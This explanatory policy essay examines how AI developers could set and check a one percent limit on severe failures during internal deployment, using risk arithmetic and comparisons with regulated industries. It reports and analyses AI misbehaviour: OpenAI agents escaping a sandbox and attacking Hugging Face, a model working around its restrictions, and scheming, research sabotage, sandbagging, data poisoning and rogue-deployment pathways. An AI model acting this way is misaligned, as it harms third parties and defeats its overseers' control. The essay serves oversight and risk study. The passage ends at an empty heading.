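# Internal deployment standards for AI systems: setting and checking a one percent limit on severe failure

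## What internal deployment is and how it can do harm

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for practical work inside the company that built it. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of the most capable general-purpose models use new models on their own code, experiments and documents before selling them, and they never sell some models at all. While a model is used only internally, the developer alone decides whether that use is safe enough. One proposal is to constrain this decision with a numerical limit, so that the company goes ahead only if the chance of a severe failure is below one percent. A severe failure here means that the system causes harm that is large and hard to reverse.

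### Where internal deployment begins and ends

Much of the vocabulary comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, which separates it from public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates it from development by requiring that the system already be performing tasks and producing value. In development, the tool exists but nobody relies on it yet.

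In internal deployment, a company uses a model's output in its own work. For example, an engineer adds the model's code to the company's software, or a researcher acts on its analysis. The term excludes training, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and evaluation, in which the developer sets test tasks to measure what the model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, follows the same division, with separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Chinese news report on the statement, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), off the live internet. Once a model enters internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's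 Slack messages, code and infrastructure, which OpenAI acknowledges raises the risk.

Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems tend to change continuously, because staff keep retraining them on company data and connecting them to other internal systems, and no customers need a stable version. A company that assesses a model's safety one month may therefore be using a somewhat different system the next.

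### What differs inside the company

Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but their own researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper explain that the company accepts more risk in return for better performance because it controls the environment and knows its users. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce capability, and that companies have weaker commercial reasons to make a product safe and reliable when no customer will see it.

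Staff may also use worse-behaved versions of a model than the public does. Nearly all the severe incidents with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, involved earlier internal versions, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic considered the final version "greatly improved", though not free of reckless and deceptive behaviour.

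Internal systems also differ from public ones in their access. Unlike a public chatbot, which cannot run code on its developer's servers, an internal research system may be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. Some employees can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. They can also link several models so that one calls on the others with little human involvement, and the users may themselves be AI systems.

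Stix and colleagues based their April 2025 description of such permissions on what seemed plausible, and acknowledged that there was no public evidence of what internal systems could access. OpenAI's November 2026 statement supports their main inference for one company. Their worry that companies might use these systems with minimal scrutiny seems less warranted, at least for Anthropic, which reports that an automated monitor checks every action on its main internal platform before it takes effect.

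Companies also use their models to build the next ones, and this use probably matters most for severe harm. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, published by Transformer, notes that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80 percent of its internal code. By August, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "led" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. But supervision is limited, since human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, The Decoder reported. If reviewers miss a flaw at this stage, it can end up in the successor model and then in the product that customers use.

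Customers, journalists, independent researchers and competitors find faults in public products, but they cannot examine a system that only its developer uses. Although some laws now require companies to report on internal use, the public still learns mostly what companies choose to disclose.

This began to change in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where an assessment calls for it. Apollo will check, among other claims, that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of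 assessors but objected that they will get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic has announced a similar plan, with access comparable to that of its own employees.

### How long it lasts and how much of it there is

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

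The number of weeks a company uses a model is a poor measure of how much it uses it, though. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, by the company's count, these agents made more than a billion decisions that month and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. A blocked action is not a severe failure, and the count doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through. According to Mint, a second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

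These figures all come from Anthropic and cover one company, but they show why the amount of use matters to any limit. At a billion decisions a month, a failure that occurs once in a billion decisions happens about once a month.

### Routes to severe harm

The route to harm that has drawn the most attention is a model acting outside its authority. Researchers trace this to misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developer or user intends. Stix and colleagues write that misalignment can arise when developers mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour during training, or when a model learns the right behaviour in training but fails to carry it over to new situations. They worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals covertly and strategically. If a company put a scheming model in charge of its research, the model could gather computing power and permissions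 while appearing to cooperate. In the extreme case, it could copy itself to servers that the company does not control.

A model can cause these harms without malice. Transformer notes that a model that tries too hard to follow an instruction may come to treat oversight as an obstacle to finishing the job. OpenAI has already had to temporarily withdraw one internal model because the model worked around its restrictions.

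Sabotage of research is quieter. Anthropic, in its risk report on Mythos Preview, numbers six pathways by which the model's own actions could contribute to serious harm, and four of them run through the company's research:

- holding back effort across safety research in general
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- planting hidden weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models
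- poisoning the data that will train those models

The other two are escape to outside computers and a lasting "rogue" deployment within the company. Research sabotage is hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a result that a model has secretly spoiled looks much like an idea that failed. The damage may also appear only after the company has trained a successor on the corrupted work, which makes it hard to date the failure, let alone count it.

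People can do harm through a model that works as intended. An employee with access to a helpful-only version could direct it to mount a cyberattack. Stix and colleagues also raise the possibility that an insider could alter training data so that later models are secretly loyal to that person. Tests of the model's own inclinations would not detect the first threat, because the model is only following instructions. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore give insider threat a separate set of indicators, which they intend mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

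The remaining route to harm is theft of the model's weights. A foreign state, criminal group or competitor that copied the weights could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. Weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, but internal deployment probably increases the risk because more people and automated systems need access to the model. A limit on failures that the system causes may or may not cover theft, depending on its wording, and a company that leaves theft out needs another standard for it.

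Stix and colleagues devote a good part of their report to a further danger. If automated research let one company pull far ahead in secret, a small group could accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions. A limit on severe failures is poorly suited to this danger because the system might never malfunction. The scenario is based on arguments about where automated research could lead, not on any incident so far. Stix and colleagues propose institutional remedies: rules on who may use the system and for what, an oversight board, and disclosure to government.

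### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, in the best-documented case of severe misbehaviour by unreleased models, agents running inside OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained control of Hugging Face servers, took credentials and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests.

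About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports these figures, which come from an independent investigation led by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems. For the investigation, three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). The public depends largely on OpenAI for information about the earlier events in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

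Relying on a developer to notice its own failures can be risky. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert. OpenAI connected the two events a day after the alert.

The incident arose in an evaluation, as OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July. The agents were taking a very difficult hacking test, with safeguards reduced so that OpenAI could measure their capabilities, and they went looking for ways to pass it. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nobody was using these agents for everyday work, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often such work goes wrong. It does show that a model can harm a third party before any release. It also shows a gap in limits worded strictly for internal deployment, which would not cover the Hugging Face attack even though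 the agents passed through infrastructure that other research in the company depended on.

The number of lesser incidents is disputed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of the full set, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and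 that the suit singles it out over something every major laboratory has found. If the state's figures are correct, an outsider estimating the frequency of such events from public reports would have counted only about a third of them.

A company about to give a new model to its own staff and agents has no such record for that model, public or private. It has to estimate beforehand how likely the planned use is to end in a severe failure, and decide whether that chance is low enough to go ahead. A one percent limit is an attempt to define "low enough" with a number.

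## Stating the limit: which failure, over how much use

One version of the one percent limit comes from *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 blog post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on safety measures against misaligned models. He describes a cautious developer as one that wants less than a 1 percent chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than a 5 percent chance if the model tries hard to subvert the safety measures. These limits are his own view of what caution would require, not a company's rule.

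A one percent limit is meaningful only if it specifies an event, an exposure (the amount of use over which the risk counts) and the conditions assumed. Shlegeris's version specifies all three, at least roughly. The event is escape and the exposure is a year. The first figure assumes no conditions, and the second assumes a model working against its safeguards.

### The event

"Escape" is ambiguous. If it means getting out of the sandbox, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped. If it means that a model copies its weights to outside computers and keeps running there, beyond its developer's control, then breaking into the servers was not enough. Neither definition covers research sabotage, which a model can carry out from inside its developer's systems.

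*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, lists further points that a limit has to settle, including causation. The minimum is the lawyers' "but-for" test, under which the harm would not have occurred without the model. That test alone would count a vast number of cases in which the model contributed only slightly, so the paper suggests counting only harm that stems directly from the system's development, deployment or use. Inside a company, it is hard to tell which harm is direct. If an engineer merges faulty code that a model wrote, and the fault later exposes customer data, both the model and the engineer contributed.

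How strict a limit is also depends on how many kinds of failure it covers. US regulators used to set three separate limits for a rocket launch, each of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which kept the total about the same. An AI company that set separate one percent limits for escape, research sabotage and theft of weights could be accepting a risk of almost 3 percent that at least one of them happens.

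A company also has to decide when the harm must occur for a failure to count. The paper suggests that twelve months may suit AI because it matches the business cycle, but notes that a biological weapon can take several years to develop and would fall outside the period. Research sabotage could fall outside it too, since the damage may occur only in a later model. A company can deal with this by counting a failure in the period when the model acted instead of when the damage occurred, but it may then not know for years whether it kept within its limit.

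### How a small rate adds up

Suppose that each session, meaning one task from start to finish, has a probability *p* of ending in a severe failure, and that the sessions are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of getting through one session safely is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* sessions safely is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

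1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Even if the chance of a severe failure is only 1 percent per session, the chance of at least one in 100 sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A modest team can run that many sessions in a day.

To keep the chance of any severe failure in a year below 1 percent, a company that runs *n* sessions a year needs a failure rate per session of about 0.01 divided by *n*. For a million sessions, that is about 1 in 100 million. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, give the same arithmetic for safety software such as reactor shutdown systems. For 99 percent confidence of no failure in 100 uses, the failure rate can be at most about 1 in 10,000, and each tenfold increase in use makes the requirement ten times stricter. Anthropic's internal agents make a billion decisions a month, so a 1 percent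 annual limit would allow them less than one severe failure per trillion decisions.

The choice of unit matters less than it seems, provided that the company also states the total amount of use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), aviation allows a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about ten million hours. Over the life of that fleet, the aviation limit is therefore equivalent to a limit of about 1 percent on the chance that a given kind of failure ever happens.

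Aviation regulators can move between the two because they define the denominator. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator on the safety of aircraft systems, takes the number of times engineers expect a failure over the operating life of all aircraft of a type and divides it by the total hours those aircraft will fly. AI developers' total use is much less stable. Anthropic's reliance on Claude for research grew so fast in 2026 that an annual limit set in February would have covered a very different amount of use by August. An annual limit therefore needs a ceiling on use, or at least a forecast, and a rule for what happens when use exceeds it.

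The limit also needs a description of the work. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability of producing a bad output and multiply together the probabilities that each query is safe, instead of raising one average to the power *n*. They find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities of a bad output. A million sessions of tidying documentation carry less risk than a million sessions with permission to launch training runs, even though the number of sessions is the same. The FAA handles the equivalent problem by including the phase of flight and any adverse conditions in its definition of a failure condition.

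### Frequency and credence

So far *p* has been a known rate, like the chance of heads on a well-tested coin. For a new model nobody knows *p*, and much of the uncertainty is about what kind of model the company has trained. This changes the arithmetic a great deal, as two imaginary systems show. Both average one severe failure per 1,000 sessions.

System A fails at random. Every session carries a 0.1 percent chance of failure, whatever happened in the others.

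System B is either sound and never fails, or flawed and fails in 10 percent of sessions. The developer can't tell which, but puts the chance of a flaw at 1 percent. The chance of failure in a given session is therefore 1 percent of 10 percent, which is again 0.1 percent.

| Number of sessions | Chance of at least one failure, system A | Chance of at least one failure, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
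| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

System B's risk of any failure stops growing at 1 percent because it depends only on whether the model is flawed, which further use does not change. Over 1,000 sessions, the expected number of failures is one for both systems. System A fails occasionally, while B has a 99 percent chance of no failures and a 1 percent chance of about a hundred.

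The 0.1 percent in system A is a frequency, the share of sessions that would fail over a long run. The 1 percent in system B is a credence, a degree of belief about a fact that is already settled. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call the first kind uncertainty "in the world" and the second uncertainty "about the world". Tossing a coin many times shows how often it lands heads, but doesn't make the next toss predictable. 100 clean sessions would cut the chance that system B is flawed from 1 percent to less than one in a million, provided that a flawed model fails as often under test as in use. After 100 clean sessions with system A, the next would still carry a risk of 0.1 percent.

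System B resembles the software that Zhao and colleagues study, which may be "perfect" in the sense that it will never fail however long it runs. Anyone who is 99 percent confident that a program is perfect can be 99 percent confident that it will get through any number of uses without failing. Zhao and colleagues explain that such a figure can mean either how strongly an observer believes that this one program is perfect, or the share of perfect programs among all those that the same development process might have produced. The second reading at least suggests looking at how earlier products of the process turned out, although years without a failure do not prove that a product was perfect.

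Large AI models are unlikely to be perfect in the sense of never failing. Littlewood and Rushby apply that idea only to extremely simple systems, and assume that complex ones will eventually fail. A real model probably combines the two imaginary systems, with some chance of being misaligned, and therefore dangerous throughout, and some rate of accidents even if it is not. A one percent limit has to cover the total risk from both.

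A developer's doubt about its own estimate can use up the whole limit. Suppose a developer is 99 percent confident that its model's failure rate is one in a trillion, but has no idea what the rate is if that belief is wrong. Failure could then be certain, so the chance of a severe failure could be as high as 1 percent, and lowering the estimate to one in a quadrillion would not help. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) works through a similar case for a safety system with a main channel and a simple backup. The assessor believes, each with 95 percent confidence, that the main channel fails less than once in 100,000 demands and that the backup has less than a 1 percent chance of being imperfect. On the most pessimistic assumptions about the remaining doubt, the system could still fail on about 5 percent of demands. If the assessor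 is also *certain* that the main channel's failure rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and the backup's chance of being imperfect is no worse than 1 in 10, the bound drops to about 1 in 100,000. A developer therefore gains a lot from safeguards that limit the damage if its main belief about the model is wrong.

Shlegeris's second figure, 5 percent, limits the chance that the model escapes if it tries hard to subvert the safety measures. Let *t* be the developer's credence that the model will try, and suppose that it escapes only if it tries. The overall chance of escape is then *t* multiplied by the chance of escape given an attempt. If the chance given an attempt is 5 percent, the overall chance stays below 1 percent as long as *t* is below 20 percent. A developer that put *t* at 50 percent would have to get the chance given an attempt below 2 percent. But a developer that put *t* just below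 1 percent would meet the overall limit with no working safeguards. Only the 5 percent limit would then require it to have safeguards, which seems a good reason to keep both limits.

### Why copies of one model fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. The copies have the same weights, so any flaw that training left in one is in all of them, and they often share instructions and tools as well. They are therefore not separate trials like those in system A. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on using groups of language models as checkers, warns that biased training data or a weakness in the prompt can make models from one family fail identically.

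Engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Rushby explain that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses will therefore fail together more often than once in a million. Copies of one model lack even the independence that comes from having separate teams.

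Two studies of AI agents on ordinary tasks found far more unbroken runs of success than single-attempt rates would predict. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of *k* successes in a row would be the single-attempt rate to the power *k*, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real agents often deviate from this. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 percent of single attempts. The formula predicts that it would succeed 20 out of 20 times on about 0.002 percent of tasks, but it did so on 47 percent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap for Anthropic's Sonnet, which passed 19.3 percent of single runs and 13.8 percent of five-run sequences, where the formula predicts about 0.03 percent.

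Neither benchmark measured severe failures, and much of the gap reflects some tasks being easy and others nearly impossible. But the gap matters for a limit on failures because it shows that the outcome depended more on which task the model received than on which run it was. If some type of task leads a model to disable its monitor, a company that gives this task to 500 copies should expect many of them to do it.

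Mixing in models from other developers helps, but less than their separate error rates suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that every model got the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, wrong. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted about half as many. Seventeen is a small number, and mathematics problems are very different from sabotage. Still, a developer that uses one model to watch another would be unwise to estimate how often both fail by multiplying their failure rates, and Littlewood and Povyakalo quote the statistician Kruskal's advice not to "multiply lightly."

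Shared flaws make the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula for independent sessions gives, as with system B, but they make the failure larger when it comes. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were exchanging messages, so they were not simply copies going wrong in parallel, but a safeguard that could stop only one agent at a time would have been of little use against either kind of failure. The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent. It also tells designers to assume that any single failure will happen, however improbable, and to make sure that it is not catastrophic. An AI company applying the same rule would assume that every copy of its model misbehaves on the same day and ask what would stop them.

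A 1 percent limit on the risk from each model does not guarantee a 1 percent limit over a year, because a company may deploy several new versions in that time. If it deploys twelve models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being badly flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 11 percent. If the flaw would come from a training method common to all twelve, that chance is lower, but if one model is flawed, several probably are.

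### A wording that can be checked

A company could write a limit that settles these points along the following lines:

> The company's credence is below 1 percent that, in the twelve months after staff first use the model for their work, the model will do at least one of the following: copy its own weights, or another model's, to computers the company does not control; take control of another organisation's computers without permission; or secretly corrupt code, data or research that the company uses to build a later model. The figure covers all copies and retrained versions of the model together, for up to ten million sessions, with the permissions and safeguards listed in the annex. It accounts for the company's uncertainty about whether the model is misaligned and whether the safeguards work. Assuming the model tries hard to defeat the safeguards, the credence is below 5 percent. An event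 counts towards the year in which the model acted, even if someone discovers it later. The company makes a new estimate before it exceeds ten million sessions or widens the permissions.

The percentages are Shlegeris's, and whether they are right is a separate question. The ten million is a placeholder. Retrained versions share one allowance because a company could otherwise start a new "first year" with every update. The wording leaves out employees who misuse the model and outsiders who steal its weights. These need their own limits, and the company should add up the total. A company that also wanted to cover attacks launched during a test, such as the one on Hugging Face, would count the first year from the model's first run with tools.

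Shorter wordings are easier to agree on and much easier to satisfy. For example, "The chance that the model causes serious harm this year is below 1 percent" includes a period and a number but doesn't define which events count as serious harm. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, one person could call the harm minor because limited data was taken, another could call it serious because of the loss of control over the servers, and the wording would not settle the disagreement.

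A limit of "fewer than 1 percent of sessions end in a severe failure" still permits almost 10,000 severe failures over a million sessions. A testing team may like this wording anyway because it resembles the pass rates the team already reports.

The most misleading of the three is probably "The chance of escape in the first year is below 1 percent, provided that the safeguards work as designed." It specifies the event and the period, but its condition removes most of the risk the limit was meant to cover. Similarly, system B has no risk at all provided that the model is sound. After almost any escape, the company could point to the safeguard that failed and say that it had kept to its limit.

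## Choosing the number: arguments for and against one percent

Shlegeris's one percent is one person's judgement of what caution requires. A company that wants to adopt it, or a critic who prefers another figure, needs a way to turn a view about tolerable harm into a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, surveys the limits in several dangerous industries and finds that regulators mainly set them by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. But AI may have no comparable industry to copy from.

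### From a tolerable loss to a percentage

The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by its size, so the highest probability people should accept is the expected loss they will tolerate divided by the size of the event. If they would tolerate an average loss of $10 million a year, the limits are as follows.

| Size of the loss | Highest tolerable chance per year |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% |
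| $1 billion | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 0.01% |

If a company tolerates an expected loss of $10 million a year, one percent is the right annual limit only for a billion-dollar event. The $10 million is invented, and choosing a real figure is a value judgement, but no figure makes one percentage fit every severity. A company that tolerated an expected loss of $1 billion a year could accept a one percent annual chance of a $100 billion event, but by the same reasoning it would have to accept a billion-dollar failure every year.

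The same calculation can also start from the limit and give the expected harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's definition of severe harm as events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If the thresholds are at least 2,000 people or $200 billion, a company whose annual risk of such harm was at the one percent limit would impose an average of at least 20 deaths or grave injuries, or $2 billion of damage, a year.

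Each row of the table uses the whole $10 million allowance. If all four sizes of event are possible and the company allows each its maximum, the expected loss is $40 million, so the company has to divide the allowance among them. It also has to divide it among deployments. Twenty deployments a year, each with a 1 percent chance of a billion-dollar failure, have a combined expected loss of $200 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Flaws that the models share would lower that chance but not the expected loss. To keep the chance of any such failure during the year to 1 percent, the company would have to limit each deployment to about 0.05 percent.

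The same thing happens across an industry. If five companies each made 20 such deployments, the chance of at least one failure among them would be about 63 percent, even though each company had kept to its limit.

Simple division treats one loss of $100 billion as no worse than a hundred losses of $1 billion. Dutch nuclear regulators instead tighten their limit with the square of the number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000, so a hundred times as many deaths makes the limit 10,000 times stricter. Applying the same rule to the table would cut the limit for a $100 billion event from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million.

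The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has leaned the other way. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, notes that research had questioned this kind of extra weighting and favours using the plain expected number of deaths. The Dutch approach seems better for AI. Over the course of a hundred separate billion-dollar failures, a company would have many chances to tighten its limit, but it may have no chance to do so once a model is running permanently beyond anyone's control.

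Shlegeris's version has a further complication because escape is a step towards harm, and the amount of harm depends on what the model does next. Koessler and colleagues observe that the likelihood of such intermediate events is usually easier to estimate, but that it is harder to decide what likelihood to allow. If one escape in 100 led to $100 billion of damage, a 1 percent limit on escape would hold the chance of that damage to 0.01 percent, as in the table. If one escape in two did, the chance would be 0.5 percent, fifty times too high. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the percentage alone is not enough to judge whether a 1 percent limit on escape is cautious.

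### Figures from other industries

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives the UK regulator's upper limits for the yearly risk of death from work activities. HSE treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for almost any group of workers, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and has a separate criterion for large accidents.

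In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a goal for limiting damage to reactor cores, and aviation regulators limit failures that could bring down an aircraft. The figures have different units and apply to different events.

| Who set it | What it limits | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | per year |
| HSE | Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | per year |
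| HSE | An accident that kills 50 or more, from one major industrial activity | 1 in 5,000 | per year |
| NRC | Core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 | per reactor-year |
| Aviation regulators | One kind of catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion | per flight-hour |
| Shlegeris | Escape of a developer's AIs | 1 in 100 | first year of deployment |

A one percent limit looks lax beside all of these except perhaps the first two, which measure something else. Suppose an AI failure with a 1 percent annual chance would kill 1,000 random people in a country of 70 million. Each resident's annual risk of dying from it would be about 1 in 7 million, which HSE would class as broadly acceptable. But the chance of the accident itself would be 50 times the level HSE considers intolerable for an event that kills 50. A company could therefore make one percent look trivial or outrageous by choosing which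 limit to compare it with. For severe failures, the criterion for large accidents is clearly the closer match.

The nuclear goal applies to a single reactor. If a country had 100 reactors, all exactly at the goal, the chance of core damage at one or more of them would be about 1 percent a year. One company's internal use of a model under a one percent limit could therefore be as likely to cause a severe failure as the whole fleet is to have core damage. Core damage is also an intermediate event, like escape, since the containment building may still hold the radioactive material in. NRC (1998) reports that a policy statement had proposed a guideline for large releases of 1 in a million per reactor-year, a hundred times stricter than the core damage goal, and that the staff then found this guideline hard to develop.

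A company that used one percent to decide whether to deploy would also be using its number differently from how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its safety goals. An NRC staff paper records guidance that the goals are for general use and "not to make specific licensing decisions." The NRC's advisory committee wanted to make the core-damage figure a fundamental goal instead of a subsidiary one, but a transcript of the committee's meeting in 2000 shows that the NRC had rejected the idea.

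Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour looks like the strictest figure in the table, mostly because an hour is short. As MathPages also calculates, it comes to 1 percent over ten million flight-hours, or 33 years of flying for the fleet described earlier. An AI company that allowed itself a 1 percent risk every year would be accepting in one year what the fleet would accumulate over about 33, though the aviation figure covers only one of the many kinds of failure an aircraft can have.

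Aviation also sets stricter limits for more severe failures. In the European bands listed by Sofema Aviation (2024), a training firm, a "remote" failure may have a probability of up to about 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour, an "extremely remote" one up to 1 in 10 million, and an "extremely improbable" one up to 1 in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that under the European rules for new vertical take-off aircraft, minor failures can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight-hour, a million times the limit for catastrophic ones.

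None of this yields a figure for AI, and the industries themselves disagree. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. HSE's criterion for large accidents comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island. Parliament discussed the study's reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Both are much more like a chemical accident than an AI model's escape is. In an earlier document on nuclear risk, available from ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, HSE likewise cautions that other industries need not have precisely the same limits.

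These limits are also a poor guide to how safe the industries are. HSE says that its limits for individuals "rarely bite". The death rate among British construction workers in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, about one twentieth of the limit for workers. An AI company that only just met a one percent limit could not claim to be following the practice of safer industries, even if it had copied the number from one of them.

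The comparison somewhat supports critics who find one percent too high for failures that could kill many people. It is barely relevant to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where the harm was to servers, credentials and data.

### Why set a limit in advance

Koessler and colleagues made the fullest early case for limits of this kind in 2024. Their most persuasive argument is that a company that has already trained an expensive model has strong reasons to accept whatever risk it estimates, and setting a limit beforehand makes that harder. A limit expressed as risk also lets the company compare different kinds of danger. Without one, it might spend heavily on preventing a cyberattack while accepting a much greater chance of research sabotage, only because different teams wrote the two rules. A regulator that sets a limit can also leave companies to find the cheapest way of meeting it,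 which matters while safety methods are changing quickly.

They also list serious objections. Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and the limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that the limit inform decisions without settling them. A company that exceeded it might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

Their main proposal is to use the limit to set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. For internal deployment, the company would first map the ways a model could escape. It would then estimate how good at hacking a model would have to be for the chance of escape to pass one percent under the existing safeguards, and require stronger safeguards before any model reached that level. Day to day, the company would measure hacking skill, which it can do far more reliably than estimate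 the chance of an escape.

Companies have mostly adopted the proposal's capability thresholds without its risk limit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers still usually define acceptable risk by capability, which captures whether a harm is possible but often neglects how likely it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in biological weapons, which identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Without a risk limit, a company may not know whether its capability threshold is strict or lax.

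Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can climb unnoticed this way, because each new model becomes the baseline for the next. Koessler and colleagues favour marginal risk for existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as ordinary cybercrime, but not for new dangers such as a rogue model. A limit on the risk of a model escaping should therefore apply to the total risk.

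### The objection from consent

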